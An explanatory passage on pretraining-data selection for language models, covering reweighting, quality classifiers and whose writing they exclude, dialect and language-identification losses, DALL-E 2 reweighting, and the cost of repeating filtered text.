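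Real models don't learn their corpora perfectly. Training reduces the average prediction error over the whole corpus, so a language that makes up a tiny share of it has little influence on the result. The model may also see too few examples to learn that language well, and so predict it poorly even when the context makes clear which language is needed.

The selection criterion also matters. If a developer collects too few forum threads but chooses them without regard to their replies, the model can still learn which replies tend to follow which questions. But if a filter deletes threads with angry replies, the model learns to predict replies that are too polite, even when the context is detailed.

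### What reweighting can repair

If the corpus contains every kind of text in the target and only the shares are wrong, a developer can correct them. Let p(x) be the share of text of kind x in the target and q(x) its share in the corpus. The correct weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

In the example with the dates, text by people who put the month first has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and text by people who put the day first has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The developer uses each day-first document nine times as often as each month-first one, or makes its prediction errors count nine times as much. The ideal model would now give April a 50% chance when the prompt has no clues.

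The method works because multiplying each corpus share, q(x), by its weight, p(x)/q(x), gives the target share, p(x). Any average over the weighted corpus, including the model's average prediction error, then equals the average over the target. OpenAI used such weights for its DALL-E 2 image generator after a filter had changed the mix of training images.

The calculation requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is above zero. If the target also includes people who give dates in the Ethiopian calendar, and the corpus contains nothing by them, calculating their weight would require division by zero, and in practice there would be no document to repeat. Weighting can correct a group's share only if the corpus contains some of its text. Survey designers impose the same condition in advance when they use a probability survey, which Yang and colleagues define as one that gives every person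 some chance of selection.

This makes missing text a more serious defect than a wrong share. If a web-scale corpus contains 0.01% of a dialect, a developer can find those documents and raise their weight. If a curated corpus contains none, there is nothing to reweight, however good the other text is. Web crawls have gaps too, and the only remedy is to collect more data, as Ipsos did when it handed out tablets. A model might still handle some missing kinds of text by generalising from related ones. For instance, it could learn to write letters from novels that contain them. The weighting formula doesn't guarantee anything about such prompts, so developers have to test them separately.

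Whether a corpus contains a kind of text also depends on how finely the kinds are divided. Giving more weight to a crawl's Gujarati pages adds no influence for Gujarati speakers who have never put anything on the web. The Census Bureau's weights had a similar weakness because they used respondents to represent nonrespondents of the same race and education.

Even when a sample includes every kind of text, a developer seldom knows p(x). We know roughly how many people speak a language, but there is no census of the text people read or the prompts they will write next year. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to decide whom or what the model is for. Estimates of q(x) can also be wrong. In India, the Facebook survey's sample was still 66% male after weighting, compared with 52% of adults. The weights relied on people's Facebook profiles, and Yang and colleagues suspect that these often gave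 a different gender from the survey answers.

Errors in the weights distort the result most when a document had a low chance of selection. Survey statisticians often weight a case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. If a document's chance was 1 in 1,000 but the developer estimates it as 1 in 10,000, the document gets ten times the correct weight. Meng warns that a few such errors can dominate the result.

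Very large weights cause problems even when they are correct. In a corpus of one million documents, giving each of 100 documents in a rare dialect a weight of 1,000 raises the dialect's share from 0.01% to about 9%. But those 100 documents then influence any average so heavily that the whole corpus is only about as informative for estimating it as 12,000 equally weighted documents. The model would also see the same 100 documents repeatedly. If none of them mentioned farming, it would not learn the dialect's word for a plough from them, however large their weights.

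## Quality filters and whose writing they remove

Developers can reweight only text that is still in the corpus, and by then filters have usually deleted most of the crawl. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, started with 200 billion documents from Common Crawl. Of every 1,000, 137 remained after cleaning rules and the removal of copies, and a quality classifier then kept 14. The classifier discards about nine in ten of the documents it sees based on a single score, so it matters what that score measures and whose pages tend to score low.

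### How developers build a quality classifier

The developer first collects examples of good text. DataComp-LM used about 200,000. For contrast, the developer adds an equal number of documents from ordinary web text. Nobody has judged these documents to be bad, and some of them are excellent.

Software then turns each document into numbers. A simple scorer counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. A more elaborate one uses a small language model to turn each document into a few hundred numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. Training finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for the good examples and low for the ordinary ones. In a word-counting scorer, "therefore" might get a small positive weight and "shopping basket" a negative one. A formula then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

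The scorer then runs on the whole crawl, so developers prefer scorers that need little compute. Last, the developer sets a cut-off. To keep the top 10%, they score a sample of the crawl, find the score that only one document in ten exceeds, and delete everything below it. This kind of cut-off is relative, so one document in ten survives whether the crawl is mostly good writing or mostly spam.

### Three definitions of good text

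For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI scored web pages on how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. It sampled pages according to these scores instead of applying a fixed cut-off, so low-scoring pages still had some chance of being included. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that this filter and deduplication reduced 45 terabytes of compressed crawl text to 570 gigabytes. For its first LLaMA model, Meta used a related definition of quality and favoured pages similar to those that Wikipedia articles cite as references.

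DataComp-LM's preferred examples are answers to questions or requests. Some come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses produced with GPT-4. The others are high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of difficult things.

Hugging Face used a third method to build FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of its FineWeb corpus. It had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, score a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, according to written criteria. Running a model of that size on every page would cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to predict those scores. FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages that score 3 or more, which contain 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

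More recent projects mix these definitions. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a small model for phones and similar devices, combined text that a language model had scored above 4, the two DataComp-LM collections, real teaching materials and machine-written textbook passages. Language models thus wrote or approved many of the examples used to decide which human writing later models see.

### How much the filters improve test scores

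Models from different developers usually differ in more than their training data. DataComp-LM holds the model size, training procedure and number of training tokens constant so that only the data varies. It offers five such set-ups, with three model sizes from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters. Its main score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% of pages under each of four definitions of good text.

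| Good examples | Average over 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages alone | 34.7 | 25.0% |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and the right-hand column separates the definitions poorly at this stage of training. The average is more informative. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, which relies on rules instead of a quality classifier, scored 36.9. The text pools differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that filtering towards Wikipedia alone gained nothing, while filtering towards question-and-answer text gained about four points.

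Other ways of scoring pages did worse than the word-counting classifier. In a comparison of smaller models, those trained on pages chosen by the classifier scored 30.2, compared with 27.5 for no extra filter and 26.1 for keeping the pages with the most important incoming links. Links already influence which pages Common Crawl fetches, and they evidently work poorly as a second filter. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training text.

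DataComp-LM's largest model, with 7 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion training tokens, scored 64% on MMLU. That is 6.6 points above the best earlier model with public training data, and training took 40% less computation. The filter does not account for all of that gain, because the final run also added mathematics and code data and refined the last phase of training. Runs on 280 billion tokens give a fairer measure of the filter's effect, with MMLU scores ranging from 35% to 44% when only the filter changed.

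In the same project's tests on about 140 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu scored 38.7 on the 22-test average, a little above RefinedWeb's 36.9 and well below the 44.1 of DataComp-LM's own corpus. The DataComp-LM team had chosen its filter using these tests, which gave its corpus an advantage over FineWeb-Edu.

Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text in training sets with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This raised the score of models trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of models trained on an early version of the researchers' own filtered corpus from 31.1 to 29.5. On these tests, at least, strictly filtered web pages were more useful than hand-picked sources.

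### What the classifiers select

The usual explanation for such gains is that the filter finds web pages resembling the good examples. Researchers at Apple dispute this. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, begin with what an ideal classifier would compute if it trained on equal numbers of good examples and crawled pages:

score = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) is how common text of kind x is among the good examples, and q(x) is how common it is in the crawl. The score increases with p(x)/q(x), the ratio used as a weight in the section on representative samples. A developer who wanted the corpus to resemble the good examples would weight text by this ratio. A filter instead keeps text only if the ratio is above a threshold, which gives a different result, as an invented example shows.

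| Kind of text | Share of good examples | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Dense reference articles | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Everything else | 10% | 67% | 0.15 | 0.13 |

If the developer keeps the top third of this crawl, the corpus contains plain explanations and reference articles. Keeping only the top 3% leaves just the reference articles, even though plain explanations make up most of the good examples. The stricter filter makes the corpus less like the examples it was supposed to match, because it selects text that is unusual on the web over text that is typical of those examples.

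Nait Saada and colleagues looked for this effect by training models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of a large crawl. As the filter got stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school-level multiple-choice questions, generally rose. The models' predictions of the good examples improved at first and then got worse. For two of the sets of good examples, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted those examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. Both measures kept improving only when the good examples were the ARC-Easy questions.

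The team then sorted one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. Strict filtering helped models predict the top groups but made them much worse at predicting the bottom ones. So the classifier also distinguishes among good examples, and in these experiments those it scored higher were also closer to the test questions.

A further experiment found that filtering towards a good set can work better than training on the good set itself, even when good text is not scarce. The researchers used a first filter to select a fifth of the crawl, enough to train on without repetition, and treated this as their good set. A model trained directly on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. They then built a second classifier to recognise that set, applied it to the crawl and kept the top 1%. A model trained on this 1% answered 53.8% correctly.

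They also tested whether the classifier score measures quality in general. For comparison, they made damaged corpora by scrambling the words in some documents. Models trained on a less scrambled corpus usually predicted the text of a more scrambled corpus better than models trained on that corpus did, because clean text is easier to learn from. Corpora ranked by classifier score showed no such order. A high score therefore meant only that text suited the usual tests, not that it was better for learning in general.

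Their models were small, and others may reject their definition of quality. A developer who cares mainly about test scores can accept the whole critique and still filter. The researchers themselves recommend filtering to remove bad text at scale, rather than to find a small subset of excellent text, and they have since retitled the paper *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. But the ratio matters for anyone whose kind of writing is common on the web and rare among the good examples, because such writing scores low regardless of its quality.

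### How the good examples shape who gets in

School newspapers offer a way to compare writers within one genre. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools. Articles from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass as high quality, though topic and style also affected the scores. The study links articles to the school's neighbourhood, so it does not show how the filter treats individual pupils from rich and poor families. The scores were also a poor measure of other kinds of merit, since they did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

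*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that covers adults and their occupations. It collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl that have an "about" page, where the owner says who they are, and used software to extract people's occupations, interests and countries. It then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site. The study measured whose pages would disappear if a developer deleted the lowest-scoring 10%, and whose would remain if the developer kept only the highest-scoring 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, it would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages in the first case and keep about 10% in the second.

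| Good examples | Most often deleted | Most often kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Reddit-linked pages | home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% | game developers 43%, game designers 39% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
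| Wikipedia | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

Each row reflects the examples its filter used. Reddit users link to pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on prize-winners and musicians. Topic explained more of the variation in scores than region or whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation. A home inspector's page probably scores low because it is about damp and wiring, and the filtered training text will contain less about both.

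All the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, partly because many company sites consist of product lists. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay editors. The quality classifiers gave lower scores to pages from people in less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was weak.

Style affects a page's score independently of its content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. With three classifiers of this type, between 5% and 7% of the pages crossed the cut-off after rewriting. Automatic rewriting is imprecise and may also have removed clutter, so style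 may not explain the whole difference. Still, these filters are more likely to exclude writers who present the same facts in a less encyclopedic style.

Part of the problem comes from the large model whose scores the classifier imitates. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students, three to a page, score 100 pages by the same written criteria, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting changed the classifier's score most, so the gap could well be smaller on ordinary pages.

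### Listed words and innocent uses

Alongside their other rules, the makers of C4 used a cruder filter that deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "dirty" and "obscene" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version made without the list.

The list removed about 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens. Deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. A single listed word was enough to delete a document, so long documents, such as medical handbooks and court records, were more likely to be deleted.

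The researchers sorted a random 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Among documents that mentioned an identity, the list was most likely to remove those that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several concerned same-sex marriage or dating.

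They also estimated the dialect of each document with a model based on 60 million American tweets and census data.

| Most likely dialect | Share of documents deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These rates are lopsided because the list contains no information about who is speaking or why, whereas the home inspectors' scores depended on which examples of good writing were chosen. Some listed words are slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves, and others are ordinary words in discussions of their lives. Classifiers that score toxicity take more of the text into account, but they can also penalise minority dialects.

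The deletions explain only a small part of the shortage of African American English in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus, and reversing a 42% loss would raise that to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage therefore arose earlier, on the web itself, in the crawl or in C4's other filters, unless the dialect model, which was trained on tweets, often misses the dialect on web pages.

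### Errors in language identification

To build an English corpus, developers use software to estimate the probability that each page is in English, then delete pages below a cut-off. The cut-off was 50% for the first LLaMA model, 65% for RefinedWeb and 99% for C4.

Lucy and colleagues tested four such programs on web pages whose authors described themselves. The programs tended to give low scores to English pages from Asia. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Eastern Asia has more sites that list industrial products, which score low in every region, but Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. A country's economic output had no significant relationship with its scores.

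The software mistook English for another language on some of these pages, particularly in passages with many names of local people, places or products. Other pages contained two languages, such as an article followed by its Chinese translation, and a program that classifies each page as a whole can reject the English half along with the rest. The study probably understates the losses, because it included only pages that scored above 50% on one of the programs.

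A developer can add practical trades to the good examples, drop the word list, or identify language paragraph by paragraph, but each remedy would address only one of the three kinds of loss.

There is less evidence about whose writing is removed by quality filters in languages other than English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic model, notes that large-scale studies of classifier-based filtering for Arabic remain limited. Its developers trained three classifiers on different mixtures of high- and low-quality text. On one set of web pages, one classifier performed poorly and another moderately well, so the choice of training examples matters in Arabic too. In *Data as Foundation*, Nguyen (2026) studied image captions and found that popular filters fit existing benchmarks too closely and systematically exclude non-English data that could have improved the models.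 Captions are short and come with a picture, so this finding may not apply to long documents.

### How OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes an attempt to correct a filter's side effects in the training data of an image generator. The company had removed violent and sexual images, and models trained on the remaining data sometimes produced more pictures of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the data by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. The web contains more sexualised images of women, and the filter's classifiers may also have mistaken more harmless pictures of women for sexual ones.

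OpenAI gave the remaining images different weights to bring the mix back towards the original. Bouchard, in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, retells the company's illustration with cats and dogs, which is easy to work through with invented numbers. Suppose a collection has 500 pictures of each, and a filter removes 100 cats and 300 dogs. The share of dogs falls from one half to one third. Dividing each animal's original share by its present one, as in the earlier weighting formula, gives its weight:

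dogs: (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5

cats: (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75

The 200 remaining dogs now count as 300 pictures, and so do the 400 remaining cats. Real images don't divide neatly into two categories, but a classifier can estimate the weights without using categories. It learns to tell images in the original collection from images in the filtered one, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a picture a 60% chance of coming from the original collection, the weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, the same as for the dogs. A quality filter uses the same kind of ratio to delete text, and the ratio can also help to correct the effects of a deletion.

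After reweighting, the 14% and 6% reductions shrank to changes of about 1% in opposite directions. Reweighting restored how often women appeared, but, as with text, it cannot bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely. For the next version of the generator, OpenAI also changed the filter itself. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that less selective filters left more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

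A developer who uses the method after a quality filter has to choose which traits to restore, such as topic or region, and leave the filter's effect on the others. Restoring the original mix in every respect would give the largest weights to the surviving pages most like spam, which would defeat the filter's purpose. Keeping the top 10% of pages within each topic, instead of the top 10% overall, has a similar effect without weights. Marin's separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics follow the same reasoning.

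### Why developers still filter

The gains in test scores are unlikely to be luck. DataComp-LM rests on 416 training runs, and datasets that did well with small models also tended to do well with 7-billion-parameter ones, with correlations of about 0.9 between the scores. Leaked answers do not explain the result either, because the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, when the team removed text that overlapped with MMLU questions. *QuRating*, which used other methods, found that a model trained on text selected for educational value did about as well as one trained on randomly chosen text for 50% more steps. It also warns that selection must balance quality with diversity. These results do not settle whether strict filters still help when training is long enough to repeat the surviving text many times.

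Leaving out the classifier would not make the corpus represent everyone fairly either. Common Crawl already favours well-linked sites, and much of what it collects is copies and product listings. The remaining rules would also remove some kinds of pages more often than others. A widely used set, which DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, checks length, repetition, symbols and common English words. In Lucy and colleagues' data, it removed 47% of pages in a group about women's fashion and 19% of those in a group about law. Some writers would also prefer to be excluded, since they never agreed to have a model trained on their work.

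The evidence for filtering does not cover everything people use the models for. DataComp-LM did not test fairness, safety or languages other than English, and it reports that its models were weaker at code and mathematics. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a 2021 study in which aggressive filtering made models worse on a wide range of tasks because the filter's measure of quality matched those tasks poorly. Average scores can also hide a large loss to a small group. If 1% of test questions concern one kind of writing, and a filter cuts the model's accuracy on them from 80% to 40%, the average falls by only 0.4 points, which a gain of a few points on the other questions more than offsets.

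## How strict a filter should be as training grows

A developer who keeps only the best text runs out of it sooner. Suppose the pool holds 1 trillion tokens and the filter keeps the best 10%, or 100 billion. A training run of 200 billion tokens uses that selection twice, but a run of 4 trillion uses it 40 times. With the whole pool, the longer run would use each document only four times. The comparisons that favoured DataComp-LM's strict filter used at most 280 billion tokens, far fewer than the longer run.

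### What a repeated token is worth

On a second pass through the same text, the model already predicts some of it well, so there is less error to correct. Part of what it still learns is the exact wording of those documents, which doesn't help it predict new text. After enough passes, its predictions of new text can get worse.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the decline. They trained models at three computing budgets and tried eight amounts of distinct text. When models read the same total number of tokens, those with less distinct text and more repetition predicted new text consistently worse. The team summarised the results in a formula:

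D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(E − 1) / R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, E is the number of passes over them, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would teach the model as much as those E passes. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that the formula approximates a sum in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. R* sets how fast the value falls. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15, so after 15 repetitions another pass is worth about 37% of the first.

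Little is lost by training on the same text four times, since four passes over 1 trillion tokens are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh ones. Forty passes over 100 billion tokens take the same amount of training but are worth only about 1.5 trillion fresh tokens, and more passes can never raise that above about 1.6 trillion. Even that limit may be optimistic, because the formula underestimated the error of some models whose predictions got worse partway through training, including models trained for 44 passes.

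The formula treats all text as equally good, so it isn't enough to set a cut-off. The next table adds invented values for quality. It assumes that a model learns as much from one fresh token in the best tenth of the pool as from two average tokens, and as much from one fresh token in the best half as from 1.3 average tokens.

| Text kept | Value of a 200-billion-token run | Value of a 4-trillion-token run |
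|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | 394 billion (2 passes) | 3.0 trillion (40 passes) |
| Best 50% | 260 billion (under one pass) | 4.3 trillion (8 passes) |
| Everything | 200 billion (under one pass) | 3.7 trillion (4 passes) |

The strictest filter works best for the short training run and worst for the long one. With these numbers, keeping all the text becomes better than keeping only the best tenth at just under 3 trillion training tokens. The moderate filter works best for the long run, so training on more tokens is a reason to loosen a filter but not necessarily to remove it.

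Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) supported this argument with measurements in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They divided web data into pools by quality and estimated how useful each pool is at first and how quickly that usefulness falls with repetition. A developer with enough computing power to train a model on six pools could instead use the best pool six times or the best three twice each. The better choice depends on the amount of computing power, and the estimates predict it without a separate training run for every combination. The researchers' models learned from images and captions, so the rates of decline may not apply to long documents.

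### A strict filter that survived repetition

The strongest evidence for a very narrow selection comes from *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind researchers first published in 2024. The paper compares 22 ways of choosing text from C4. One method, Ask-LLM, prompts a language model to judge whether a passage is informative and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the passage's score. Another, Density, ignores quality and selects for coverage, favouring passages unlike most others in the corpus so that rare kinds of text are included alongside common ones.

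Every model trained on 524 billion tokens. C4 has 184 billion, so a model trained on the full corpus went through it almost three times, and a model trained on a tenth of it went through that tenth more than 28 times. The researchers expressed each result as the size of the model that would perform equally well after training on all of C4. Their larger models had 800 million parameters.

| Text used | Equivalent model size |
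|---|---|
| All of C4 | 800 million |
| A random tenth | 713 million |
| A tenth chosen by Density | 802 million |
| A tenth chosen by a conventional quality classifier | 797 million |
| A tenth chosen by Ask-LLM | 1.5 billion |

The random tenth helps to separate the effect of repetition from that of text quality. Training on it 28 times hurt performance about as much as making the model 11% smaller, a mild penalty. Coverage-seeking selection made up the loss, and Ask-LLM did far better than the full corpus. The conventional classifier only matched the full corpus, so a narrow selection was clearly worthwhile only with the better quality filter, Ask-LLM. The other methods came close to Ask-LLM once they kept at least 60% of the text.

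The penalty may be mild partly because the model is small, at 800 million parameters. C4 has 230 distinct tokens per parameter, and a model this size may have little capacity to learn from more. The 1.5 billion figure is also extrapolated from a trend across test scores, and the gains were uneven. Ask-LLM raised the model's MMLU score from 40.7 to 44.2 but did not change its averages on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard sets of language-understanding tests.

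Scoring text with the better judge also takes a lot of computing time. In one example, scoring C4 took 10 units and training took 24. Training on the selected text could take 44% less time, but the total including scoring would still be 23.4 units. A developer saves much computing time only by reusing the scores for later models.

### Rankings that change with scale

Developers usually compare filters on small models and then use the winner for a large one. This works only if the ranking stays the same. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested the assumption with more than 2,000 models and 23 versions of Common Crawl text. They filtered some versions, removed copies from others, and had a language model rewrite the rest. For each version, they fitted a standard formula for the loss, which is the average prediction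 error on held-back text:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error from too small a model, the second is the error from too little training text, and E is the error that would remain if N and D were unlimited. The coefficients A and B scale the first two errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.

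An invented example shows why the exponents matter. Suppose the middle term is 2/D^0.2 for one corpus and 3/D^0.3 for another, with D in billions of tokens. At 10 billion tokens, the first corpus has the smaller error, 1.26 compared with 1.50. At 1,000 billion, the second does, 0.38 compared with 0.50. The errors are equal at about 58 billion tokens, so a developer who tested only below that point would choose the wrong corpus for a long run. If data choices changed only the coefficients B, the corpus that was better at one training length would be better at every length.

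Ardalani and colleagues found that data choices change both the coefficients and the exponents of the fitted curves, which often cross. The choice of text also changed the best number of tokens per parameter for a given computing budget, by a factor of up to 182 at roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

These large-scale figures are projections. The biggest models had 8 billion parameters and the longest runs used 200 billion tokens, so small errors in an exponent could move a crossing a long way. The fitted values also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. For the filtered versions, rankings based on those values agreed only moderately across kinds of test text.

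Removing copies was a much safer way to be strict. The study projected that exact deduplication, which left 83% of the text, would cut the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 100. That factor seems too large to rely on, but some reduction makes sense, since copies make a model train repeatedly on text that nobody chose to repeat.

*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, shows a possible crossing in actual test scores. The developers trained models of four sizes on each of three English web corpora, using 20 tokens per parameter. A large corpus built from several Common Crawl snapshots had the best average English score at 111, 256 and 590 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, a corpus from a project that designs filters for fixed computing budgets moved ahead, 43.82% to 43.50%. The report gives only one score for each combination of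 corpus and model size, and a third of a point could be chance. The longest run also used only about 26 billion tokens, so these tests tell us more about the choice of corpus at different model sizes than about the harm from repeating text.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan ran a larger test of breadth in *CuraWeb*. They argue that filtering by a single quality score narrows a corpus too much. The usual cleaning rules would have kept 33% of their documents, so they loosened the rules and kept 87%. They then used a model to score documents on several qualities, such as coherence and completeness, and removed those that failed on any of them. In the final selection, quality counted for 60% of a document's score and difference from other documents for 40%. The resulting corpus has 2 trillion tokens. Its three largest subject areas make up 26.5% of the documents,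 compared with 48.2% in FineWeb-Edu.

The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora. CuraWeb averaged 48.07% over ten tests, followed by DataComp-LM's corpus at 46.25%. FineWeb-Edu came last at 44.26%, although it had the best score on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Nearly nine-tenths of CuraWeb's lead over DataComp-LM's corpus came from three tests of academic knowledge and school mathematics, and CuraWeb scored lower than that corpus on three of the other seven tests.

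When the researchers extended the two leading runs to 1 trillion tokens, CuraWeb's lead grew from 1.82 to 1.95 points. They think its variety protects against the diminishing returns of repetition. But a corpus of 2 trillion tokens can supply a run of 1 trillion without a complete pass, so the test provides little evidence about repetition. It does show that a broader selection can keep its advantage when training is five times longer. The researchers designed CuraWeb themselves and didn't test stricter and looser versions of it at both lengths.

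### Textbooks, an encyclopedia and the news

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known example of training on a much narrower corpus. Their developers replaced much of the web text with material that resembles textbooks, some of it written by other language models. The first phi model competed with larger ones after training on a corpus of 7 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with web-scale corpora. Sachdeva and colleagues cite phi-2 as evidence that expert-level curation can let a model outperform others up to 25 times its size.

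Finished models differ in training methods and duration as well as text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Textbook prose with exercises also resembles the exam questions in many benchmarks, so a high score may overstate how well a model trained on it handles informal messages or obscure facts. Ardalani and colleagues included web pages rewritten as textbook-style text, question-and-answer pairs and clearer prose among their 23 versions. They report that mixtures of rewritten and ordinary web text consistently gave lower loss than either alone, and that the best proportion depended on the scale.

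Much smaller experiments make it easier to see what a model learns from a narrow source. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained matching models on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and on text from BabyLM, a research competition for models trained on limited data. The BabyLM text includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. Its median document has 5 words, compared with 318 in the encyclopedia. The models had 58 million to 705 million parameters, and each was trained on 10 million or 37 million words.

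The BabyLM models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in all 20 comparisons. The Britannica models won 18 of 20 comparisons on Entity Tracking, which tests whether a model can work out where objects end up after being moved between boxes. Britannica's long articles on single subjects may have helped, though the researchers had no direct evidence of the cause. Both groups scored about the same on a test of basic world knowledge.

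In the main pair of small models, increasing the training text from 10 million to 37 million words cut Britannica's lead on Entity Tracking from about 20 points to 5 and widened its deficit on grammar from about 8 points to 11. Entity Tracking scores varied a lot between training runs, and some were below chance, so the direction of that change is more reliable than its size. Both corpora are small selections made by people, so the experiment shows that models learn different skills from them but doesn't compare strict filtering with a full web crawl.

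In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) collected a curated corpus of 4.4 million Armenian news articles and compared it with Armenian web crawls. They trained models with 410 million parameters on each source and on a combination, then measured how many bits each model used to encode each byte of unseen text. Fewer bits are better, because a model that predicts text well can compress it more.

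| Training text | News articles | Web text | Wikipedia | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated news | 0.419 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.561 |
| CulturaX, a web corpus | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.610 | 0.545 |
| Both | 0.426 | 0.545 | 0.603 | 0.532 |

Models trained on each corpus were better at predicting text like that corpus, and models trained on the combination were close to the best on every test set. Some of the web and Wikipedia test passages also appeared in the crawls, which gives models trained on the crawls an advantage. But the combination still led on the three test sets where the researchers found no overlap, and its lead was larger in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

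Breadth may not explain the whole gain. All the models trained for the same number of tokens, so the model trained only on news went through its corpus four times, while the one trained on both went through its text about 1.7 times. The formula above predicts only a small loss from four passes, which suggests that the added variety accounts for much of the gain. In separate runs, scores kept improving up to eight passes over the news. Those runs were also longer, so they show that training on the same articles again is better than stopping, but not that repeated articles are as good as new ones.

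The narrow corpus did more damage when the team used it to adapt Gemma, an existing Google model, to Armenian. With news as the only Armenian text, the model became more fluent, but its score on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 62% to 41%. When the team adjusted the model's internal numbers more slowly, the score fell only to 55%. Replacing a small part of the news with translated mathematics and science problems, which made up 6% of all the training text, raised the score to 72%. These problems were also a narrow, carefully checked collection, and they appeared seven to nine times in training. A version trained on a larger set of problems with little repetition did about as well, so repeating a small specialised source can be harmless when it is mixed with broader text.

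### When a narrow corpus wins

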